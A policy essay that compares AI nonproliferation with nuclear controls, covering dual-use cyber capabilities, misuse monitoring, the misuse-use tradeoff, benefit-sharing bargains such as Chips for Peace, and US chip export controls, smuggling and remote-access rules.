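The 2026 order assesses attack and defence together because both can require the same work. Suppose a program for opening images fails to check how large a file is, so a malformed file can overwrite other data in the computer's memory. Someone reads the code, notices the missing check and makes a file that crashes the program. The program's maintainer wants that file to confirm the flaw and test the repair, while an attacker wants it as the first step towards taking over other people's computers. If a model did the work, the request, the reasoning and the result could be the same in both cases.

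After finding a flaw, a defender reports it privately, the maintainer writes a patch and users install it, while an attacker tells nobody and uses the flaw. By then the model may have finished its part. Breaking into a network doesn't always identify an attacker either, because companies pay testers to break into their own networks. Testers have permission and attackers don't, but the code is no different.

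A regulator could set a limit short of the weapon, like the 20 percent line for uranium enrichment, for example by allowing models to find software flaws but not to write working attacks. This would hinder peaceful use more than the uranium limit does, because few civilian reactors need highly enriched fuel, while defenders often need a working attack to show that a flaw is serious and should be fixed ahead of many others.

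Order 14409 is meant to give defenders a head start, without separating peaceful uses from harmful ones. Participating developers give the government 30 days to examine a model before it goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The think tank IAPS describes a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for flaws, confirming them and distributing patches. The head start helps only if defenders repair their systems before attackers get comparable models.

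### Judging by user, context and volume

Hickey writes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. He suggests giving vetted researchers access to more capable versions of a model, and monitoring platforms for abuse. For software flaws, a provider would have to observe at least the following:

| Evidence | What the provider must see |
|---|---|
| User | A verified identity and employer, and signs that the same person still controls the account |
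| Context | The whole task rather than one request, the systems that the model touches, and proof that their owner agreed |
| Volume | Totals over weeks and across all of a customer's accounts, and how many unrelated organisations the work concerns |

With this evidence, a provider can often tell a bank checking its own software from a stranger probing a thousand banks. But the bank has now given the provider a list of its unrepaired flaws. This is the conflict between detection and disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe describe, with a commercial customer in the place of the inspected state.

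Monitoring also produces many false alarms, because attackers are rare. If 100 of a million customers working on software flaws were attackers, a monitor that caught 95 percent of attackers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Vetting customers before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities reduces this problem, because the provider examines a few thousand applicants closely instead of making guesses about a million customers. But it also shuts out honest people who lack an employer or documents to support their application.

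Governments can similarly judge each other by conduct. Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour when states cannot verify limits on capabilities. Klyman and Piliero point to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, which did not require either country to give up its ability to carry out such theft. Vaynman and Volpe admit that this approach lets a state respond only after the damage is done. Responding late may be tolerable when the harm is stolen designs, but much less so when it is an engineered disease.

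A provider can weigh user, context and volume only when it hosts the model. The developer of an open-weight model has to judge its likely uses before release, when there are no users to observe.

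## The cost of denying a technology with broad civilian benefits

Nobody can cleanly separate the harmful uses of a frontier model from the peaceful ones, so a control strict enough to stop the harmful uses will block some peaceful ones too. Nuclear controls also block some peaceful uses, and governments have accepted this partly because the nuclear powers offered peaceful technology in return for restraint, and partly because most countries could manage without the few items that suppliers withheld.

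### The nuclear bargain

In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) predicted that other nations, possibly all of them, would eventually learn to make the bomb. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency, which would store it safely and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and electricity for "power-starved areas". He said the plan could start small, without waiting for everyone to accept a system of worldwide inspection. Two months later he proposed changing American law to permit this kind of cooperation. When the International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

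Article IV of the NPT makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy conditional on "conformity with Articles I and II", so a non-nuclear-weapon state has that right only while it forgoes nuclear weapons. The treaty text published by UNODA also requires inspections to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. Engineers then hoped to use these explosions to dig canals and harbours, but the promised benefits never materialised.

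### Why denial was affordable, and who complained

The suppliers were strictest about enrichment and reprocessing. A country that wants nuclear electricity needs neither, because it can buy a reactor and its fuel. At the start of 2026, 31 countries were running nuclear power plants, according to RenewEconomy. Fourteen countries have significant enrichment plants, so at least 17 of the 31 run reactors without one. A few of these use natural uranium, and the rest buy enriched fuel or enrichment services abroad.

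Countries can also do without nuclear power. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) puts nuclear power's share of the world's electricity at 9 percent, down from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s, although the amount generated was a record. Even a complete ban would have left more than 90 percent of today's electricity supply in place, and the actual controls prohibited far less.

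Many non-nuclear states still think they have given up too much. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, Indonesia spoke for the treaty's members in the Non-Aligned Movement (2026), a bloc of mostly developing countries. It called peaceful cooperation part of the treaty's "grand bargain" and complained of "undue restrictions" by export-control groups that exclude developing countries. It also objected that some nuclear-weapon states had supplied countries outside the treaty. In another statement, the Non-Aligned Movement argued that any limit on transfers to a state under full IAEA inspection violates the letter and spirit of the treaty.

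New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* sets out the American position that a state earns the benefits of civilian nuclear technology by meeting its nonproliferation duties, and that suppliers have duties of their own under Article I. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) describes the dispute over Article IV as still unresolved after more than half a century.

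Much of the complaint is about dependence on suppliers. The Non-Aligned Movement claimed a sovereign right to the full nuclear fuel cycle, including enrichment, and urged caution about schemes to guarantee fuel supplies to buyers. Buying fuel is usually cheaper than building an enrichment plant, but the seller can stop selling, so a country that gives up enrichment may lose some of its freedom to act even if it loses little money.

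### What a ban on AI would take away

AI already has far more direct users than any nuclear technology that suppliers withheld. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December, its chatbot, ChatGPT, had over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

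Business adoption is lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses were using AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. Large firms use AI more, so the share is higher when surveys count workers instead of companies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025.

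In science, the same program can produce both harmful and useful results. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a system that designs molecules for new drugs, and reversed the setting that penalised toxicity. Within hours, on a laptop from 2015, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A regulator who withheld MegaSyn to prevent this would also withhold a tool for finding medicines.

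These figures show how widely people use AI, but little about how much benefit any particular control would take away. Most proposals for denial concern frontier models or the chips to train them, and someone who loses a frontier model can usually fall back on an older one, much as a country without reactors can burn gas. The loss is then only the extra benefit the frontier model provided, which may be close to nothing for someone drafting letters but most of the value for a team working on a hard chemistry problem. The loss is much larger when a control affects everyone, as with the American order of June 2026 that led to the shutdown of two Claude models for all users.

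### Other costs of denial

Denying a technology deprives its would-be users of the benefits. The supplier also loses sales and influence, and how much it loses depends on whether buyers can get the technology elsewhere. If a refused customer finds an equally good model from a rival country, the customer loses little, but the control has achieved little and the rival gains the revenue and the relationship. Counting both the full loss of benefits and the full loss of customers against the same refusal would be double counting.

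The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI chips, which sorted countries into tiers, drew this kind of criticism. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, reports objections from the Semiconductor Industry Association and others that the rule kept American companies out of key markets, and argues that controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. Controls also give customers who fear being cut off a reason to build what they used to buy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) wants the US to enforce its chip controls more strictly but also to give other countries access to useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for frontier computing power of their own.

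Denial can also weaken defence. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who wrote on AI nonproliferation for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point to automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. These tools have long been far better than unaided people, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. The comparison is limited because a capable model, unlike a fuzzer, can plan an intrusion, but keeping such a model from everyone would also deny it to defenders, such as a hospital's security team.

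Finally, enforcement requires surveillance, because someone has to check who the customers are, what they ask for and where the chips go. The amount of surveillance tends to rise as the other burdens of denial fall, since a rule that lets legitimate researchers through requires much more knowledge of customers than a blanket ban does.

Some restrictions make the technology more useful, which partly offsets the benefits they deny. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of spam filters. It cites an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in fighting it, and email would be much less useful.

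### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell also provide a way to put harm and benefit into one calculation, which they call the misuse-use tradeoff. It multiplies two ratios:

tradeoff = (total harm from misuse ÷ total benefit from use) × (share of harm removed ÷ share of benefit removed)

The paper calls the first bracket the value ratio and the second the targetedness ratio. One sentence in the paper inverts the second ratio, but the formula and the later discussion use the version given here. The product of the two ratios is the harm a restriction averts divided by the benefit it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage, provided the cost of running it is small.

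Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model brings $10 billion a year in benefits beyond what the next-best model would provide, and that it adds a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack costing $200 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, a fifth of the benefit. A restriction is then worth having only if the share of harm it removes is more than five times the share of benefit it removes.

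| Restriction | Harm averted | Benefit lost | Tradeoff | Net effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 100% ($2.0 billion) | 100% ($10.0 billion) | 0.2 | −$8.0 billion |
| Block all work on biology and software flaws | 80% ($1.6 billion) | 10% ($1.0 billion) | 1.6 | +$0.6 billion |
| Block that work except for vetted users | 70% ($1.4 billion) | 2% ($0.2 billion) | 7 | +$1.2 billion |

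The danger is the same in every row, but the restrictions range from clearly harmful to clearly worthwhile, depending on how narrowly they are targeted. Vetting has the best result even though some attackers get through it.

The result also depends on the probability of an attack, which nobody can measure well. If it were 10 percent a year, withdrawing the model would yield a net gain of $10 billion, blocking all such work $15 billion, and vetting $13.8 billion. The cruder block would then yield a larger net gain than vetting, although vetting would still have the higher ratio. The ratio is a good test of whether a restriction is worth having, but a poor way to choose between two that pass, because a rule that stops one attacker and burdens nobody else has a very high ratio but little effect.

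The calculation also applies to false alarms. With the original numbers, and if honest users benefit equally, a monitor that blocked 95 percent of attackers and 1 percent of honest customers would avert $1.9 billion of harm and lose $0.1 billion of benefit. A monitor can therefore be worthwhile even if most of the people it blocks are honest, though those people need a quick way to appeal.

Real filters can be much less accurate than this. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text that had a true positive rate of 26 percent and a false positive rate of 9 percent. A misuse filter with a ratio no better than that, about three to one, would fail the test in the example. The tool was an early one built for a different job, but it shows why one can't assume a restriction will be narrow.

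They generally prefer measures that act later, by limiting the damage from misuse or punishing it, because by then there is more evidence of what the user was doing. They think restricting a capability is more likely to be warranted when the possible harm is large, the later measures are weak and the restriction can be precise. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. It is hard to defend against a nuclear attack, and relying on the threat of retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who can get these weapons.

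### The argument that extraordinary measures cost too much

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI poses risks of misuse, but argue that "extraordinary" government intervention is extraordinarily costly. In their account an intervention is more extraordinary the more it:

- acts on anticipated harm instead of demonstrated harm;
- restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses ordinary lawmaking through executive orders or emergency powers.

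These critics consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure and export controls on chips a modest one. They mainly object to a regime that tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation altogether. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a bottleneck that is hard to get around. With AI, they say, open-weight models and hosted access put the public at most a few months behind the frontier. A government serious about denial would have to restrict both, which would mean licensing models and deciding what companies and researchers may publish. They expect those powers to become permanent, since AI will not be the last powerful digital technology.

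Their best historical evidence is encryption. The US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed back doors to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials had seen the criminal uses, but the benefits that would have been lost were far larger than they appeared at the time.

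Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. For biological threats, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They consider these measures far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation. They also consider them less brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheap could undo a regime that relies on a single chokepoint.

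The claim that resilience is cheaper than denial is a judgement, because its proponents don't put figures on either. They also admit that resilience needs cooperation among many bodies, which the US government has been poor at, and that the early internet had a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites. A fair comparison would consider how much resilience and how much denial governments are likely to deliver. Some of the proposed resilience measures are also forms of denial. A company that refuses a suspicious order for DNA is withholding a physical input, as a nuclear supplier does when it refuses a sale. So for biology the disagreement is partly about which item to withhold. DNA seems a better candidate than a general-purpose model, because few people need dangerous sequences and nobody can download physical DNA.

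### Narrower access

One answer to the objection that controls deny people the civilian benefits of AI is that a government or company could give some users access to a model without releasing it to everyone. In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security described an arrangement in which a country that accepted controls would get easier access to very capable models for scientific discovery, but not for making biological weapons.

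For a system like MegaSyn, Anderljung and Hazell suggest hosted access with a filter that withholds any compound above a set level of toxicity. Researchers working on antidotes could apply to see the withheld compounds, and the provider would log what each person received. This scheme would tier access by both capability and user. It would preserve most of the benefit and address Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to cutting off the public. It does less about their worry over state power, since somebody must decide who counts as a researcher. The scheme also would not have stopped the two researchers who found the toxins, because they had built MegaSyn from public data and software, but it would reduce the number of people able to do the same.

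### Chips for Peace

A second answer is to compensate those who bear the cost. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts the nuclear bargain into three commitments for the United States, its allies and most other states willing to join:

1. Members regulate frontier AI at home against catastrophic risks.
2. The countries that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
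3. Members coordinate to keep high-risk systems away from non-members, using export controls, security rules for model weights and possibly mechanisms built into chips.

The second commitment gives countries a reason to accept the other two. O'Keefe lists subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity for running them, training, and cash, and would let recipients lead in saying what they want. A country that broke the rules would be expelled and lose access to the chips and software. The threat was credible in 2024 because, by his figures, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

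He acknowledges that a member might take the benefits and then leave. India used a Canadian research reactor, supplied as peaceful aid, to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. A provider can switch off hosted access and a donor can stop sending cash, but nobody can recall a file of weights, and recovering chips from an unwilling government would be very difficult. The safest benefits to give are therefore those that leave the recipient most dependent. States that insist on a right to enrich their own uranium, and are wary of promises to supply fuel, may well be as wary of promises of hosted AI, and some are already trying to build their own AI.

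The offer also has to be worth something. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA because of "the carrots", which include help with radiotherapy and with building power plants. He liked the idea of an agency to spread the benefits of AI, but in 2023 he saw no market failure that would stop them from spreading without one. Usage since then supports his view. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week without a treaty, and most of them pay nothing. A government that accepted the offer would therefore give up some of its freedom for a service its citizens already have.

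That objection is strong for ordinary chatbots but weaker for benefits that companies have no reason to provide. O'Keefe worries that the first countries to develop advanced AI will take an outsized share of its gains, and that workers will lose income if AI replaces their labour. Cash transfers would help with both problems, but selling chatbot subscriptions doesn't. Markets also can't distribute technology that governments withhold. If the most capable models for finding software flaws went only to vetted organisations in a few countries, other governments would have good reason to bargain for access, for their own defence. But the value of that access would come from the restriction, and countries outside the arrangement could fairly complain, as the Non-Aligned states do about nuclear exports, that the suppliers had closed a market and then demanded concessions for access to it.

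A rival supplier can undercut the offer. O'Keefe expects China to compete by offering technological aid with fewer conditions, and he concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China joined it.

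## Chips as the chokepoint

O'Keefe's bargain, like most plans to keep frontier AI from spreading, works only while buyers cannot easily get advanced chips elsewhere. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues for controlling chips partly because hardware is tangible and comes from few suppliers. It adds that large training runs are easy to detect, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and that computing power is simple to measure.

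Chips are compared to fissile material because the two have much the same properties. But uranium or plutonium becomes part of the bomb, while chips are only used to make and run the model. In that respect they are more like gas centrifuges, which produce the dangerous material and can then produce more of it. Training compute then corresponds to the work of enrichment, and the weights to the enriched uranium. This comparison is less encouraging for advocates of chip controls because centrifuges have spread to several countries, though a leading AI chip is far harder to make than a basic centrifuge.

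### Why so few companies can make them

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory. Four steps in its production are hard for outsiders to copy.

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which machines from the Dutch company ASML produce by firing lasers at droplets of tin. Less than 1 percent of the light's energy reaches the silicon, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Early machines cost over $100 million, and even Intel doubted that the method would work. ASML persisted and is still the only seller of EUV machines. Export controls keep them out of China, where the chipmaker SMIC uses older machines and exposes each layer several times. This is slower and more expensive, but it got SMIC to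 a 7-nanometre process in 2022, further than most experts had expected.

Taiwan's TSMC leads in chip fabrication because keeping defects rare takes long experience with expensive plants. According to the research group Epoch AI, TSMC's 3-nanometre process fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the best process that China's SMIC has in mass production fits 113 million. A designer can compensate for lower density with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shrank its dies for 2026, probably for this reason.

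**High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** A logic die sits idle if data reach it too slowly, so manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies and link it to the logic die through thousands of tiny connections. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. China's main producer, CXMT, is about two generations behind.

**Design.** Nvidia's lead comes from its software as well as its chips. Developers have written for that software for years, and it gets more of the rated speed out of the hardware. Design is still the weakest of the four barriers, because Huawei can already design a usable chip but struggles to get enough of them made.

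At present, memory limits Huawei more than logic does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of computing power to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chokepoint is therefore a set of bottlenecks, and the tightest one can change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the controls also rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

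### How the rules define a controlled chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by the bits makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, because a chip typically does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800.

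The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the same processing performance but had slower links. CSIS counts 790,000 of them sold to China before the next rule stopped the sales. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. Small, dense chips now need a licence if their TPP is 1,600 or more, so a company cannot avoid the rule by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia then made the H20 for China, with about half the permitted TPP but fast memory, which makes it suitable for running models.

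Uranium enriched to 19 percent is much less useful for a bomb than uranium enriched to 90 percent, but a chip just below a legal limit is nearly as good as one just above it. Regulators therefore keep revising the rules to cover chips that the manufacturer designed to fall just below the previous limit.

A licence requirement also lets the government approve sales. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20. It relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. By late November 2026 American companies had approval to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, according to the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The chips include Nvidia's H200, whose TPP matches the H100's and is more than three times the 2022 limit. The Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military.

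### From country tiers to rented chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control where chips went worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners could buy almost freely.
- Most other countries faced a cap on imports, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years, with room for more if approved companies ran the data centres.
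- Arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Macau stayed largely shut out.

The rule would also have put the weights of some models under export control. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

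The tiers improved on a simple embargo on China by limiting the supply of chips in countries from which smugglers could forward them or owners could rent them out. Renting was a large gap because BIS had stated in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore legally serve customers in countries to which nobody could ship the same chips without a licence.

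BIS narrowed this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes four main changes:

1. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
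2. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.
3. Chip factories and packagers have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for certain foreign designers is not a controlled one.
4. The Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

The document uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "AI", because Executive Order 14434 required agencies to change the term. SI means the same thing as AI here, not AI that far surpasses humans, so a licence for an "SI semiconductor" is a licence for an ordinary AI chip.

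"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. At the training rate used earlier, a customer with that many chips would need almost four years to train the example model with 400 billion weights. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct frontier training, but far too high to stop anyone from using a finished model, since 760 chips would fill 95 servers and each server can run one. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see, so a data centre's operator has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

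### What the controls have held back

H100-equivalents, which express a stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same rated speed, put the main quantities on one scale.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | About 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | About 880,000 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Operating at Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 (36,000 to 141,000) |
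| Needed for the earlier training example in 65 days | 16,000 |
| Rental threshold in the November 2026 rule | About 760 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's figures. In June 2026 testimony, the Hudson Institute, which supports the controls, cited a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American production. Huawei can't meet demand at home, and Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that it had put off selling its AI chips abroad.

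The same gap appears at a single site, Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined satellite images of the campus for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that inferred the site's electrical power and likely number of chips. They estimated its capacity at about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, although Horinger is probably among the largest in China.

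Most of Horinger's chips are Huawei's 910C, and Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and Korean memory inside that model. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, so part of the site's capacity comes from past leaks, which makes it weaker evidence of what China can make alone. Export controls are only one cause of the gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also attributes it to a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

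A small share of the world's chips can still be enough for a particular purpose. Horinger could in theory complete the training example in about two weeks if its owner devoted the whole site to it and the chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, which they probably don't. Running models is easier than training them. Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, with cheaper memory for the stage of answering a request that needs the least bandwidth. That version can do this work without using scarce HBM.

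### How chips get through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of dealers by their likely sales. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but the answer depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known, which could be a tenth or four-fifths. Epoch AI's combined median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

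In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes a congressman who said the diversion would be the largest export-control violation in American history. In a Texas case, a ring allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

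American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own checks found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Tatlow, 2026, *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*), and no charges were public at the start of December. Nvidia has since announced that some data centres abroad must use software that verifies their chips' location.

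China may get more compute from rented chips than from smuggled ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent commercially. Chinese companies use an unknown share of these. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* names remote access, along with smuggling, as the main reason nobody can give a reliable total. The new rule should reduce such rentals, though Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about whether past rentals were legal contestable.

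The rule also would not appear to affect a European or American company that runs a Chinese open-weight model for its own customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread this way. This does nothing for China's ability to train models, but it weakens the hope that chip controls will determine whose models the world uses, so whether it counts as a leak depends on what the controls are meant to achieve.

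Licensed sales may be the largest flow of chips to China. If sellers deliver all 880,000 chips that Washington has approved, those chips would add more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

### Where the comparison with fissile material fails

Chips share some features with centrifuges and some with neither centrifuges nor uranium.

| | Fissile material | Centrifuge | AI chip |
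|---|---|---|---|
| Main buyers | Governments and utilities | A few enrichment companies | Businesses of every kind |
| Used up in making or using the product | Yes | No | No |
| Becomes obsolete | No | Slowly | Within years |
| Can serve a distant customer | Only by shipment | Yes, but the product still needs shipping | Yes, over a network |
| Many poor units can replace a few good ones | No | Yes | Largely |

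AI chips are mass-produced, and Nvidia alone will sell nearly 6 million in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they are harder to detect at borders than nuclear material. But a frontier training run needs thousands of chips in one place, and they give off heat that satellites can detect indirectly. One student in Epoch AI's list of smugglers moved six chips, too few to threaten anyone's lead. A determined government might still hide a cluster, and CSIS suggests using an aluminium smelter as cover because smelters already use enormous amounts of electricity.

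A chip can train one model after another, so a single successful diversion remains useful for years, whereas a thief who steals enough uranium for one bomb can make only one.

Obsolescence reduces the advantage that smuggled chips give a rival. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. If that growth continued and smuggling stopped, the same chips would make up under 1 percent a year later and about 0.3 percent after two. But old chips still work, as plutonium stolen in 1970 would, and can do everything they did when they were new. Obsolescence therefore protects a lead over a rival and does little against a group that wants one particular capability.

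Countries without enrichment plants have long bought enrichment from others, and the product arrives as fuel that inspectors can count. But a company that rents chips can train a model abroad and bring the weights home as a file. Renting still leaves the supplier with more control than selling, because the supplier can see who the customer is and cut off access, while nobody can switch off a smuggled server in Shenzhen. A rule that drives Chinese customers from rented American chips to smuggled or domestic ones would give up some of that control.

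*Substitution.* Many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones, whereas no amount of reactor fuel will make a practical bomb without further enrichment. Huawei's best chip for 2026 has less than a sixth of the rated speed of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei compensates by linking hundreds or thousands of chips into one system. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the Huawei chip and $40,000 for the B300, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia. Huawei's approach also uses more electricity and loses more time while chips wait for data from one another. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* therefore treats a concentration of the best chips as a greater concern than a thousand chips below the threshold. For now, the shortage of HBM also prevents Huawei from making enough weak chips to catch up.

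Uranium enriched below a certain level is impractical for a weapon, but computing power has no comparable threshold. Chip controls can therefore only make a given model slower and more expensive to produce.

### Whether a lead in quantity is enough

Defenders of the controls mostly accept this. CSIS writes that the controls aim to raise the price of entry, not to achieve a perfect embargo. If a frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030, a mixture of smuggled, outdated and domestic ones will no longer be enough. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage over China in AI computing power, which he puts at about nine to one, will matter more as AI improves. When people do the research, extra chips help only if someone has experiments to run on them. Once AI systems do much of the research, nine times the chips can run about nine times as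 many AI workers, whether in research, the economy or the armed forces.

CSIS also gives the best reason for doubt. National totals matter less than whether one Chinese developer can gather enough chips to match a leading American training run, and its projections for the end of 2025 suggested that China could do so for some time. A government that directs chips to a single project can partly offset a large national disadvantage, but it would have to take those chips from companies that use them to serve customers and earn the money for the next generation.

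Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, holds that bans backfire because they push Chinese rivals to innovate, while sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest, but others have also seen bans encourage Chinese alternatives. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how the 2022 ban led Chinese developers to plan for hardware other than Nvidia's. It is less clear that sales would keep customers dependent, since China restricted imports of the H20 when the US allowed them again. The chip controls may have given Huawei its customers, but demand alone doesn't produce HBM or EUV machines, and the controls on equipment and memory have kept Huawei from supplying those customers.

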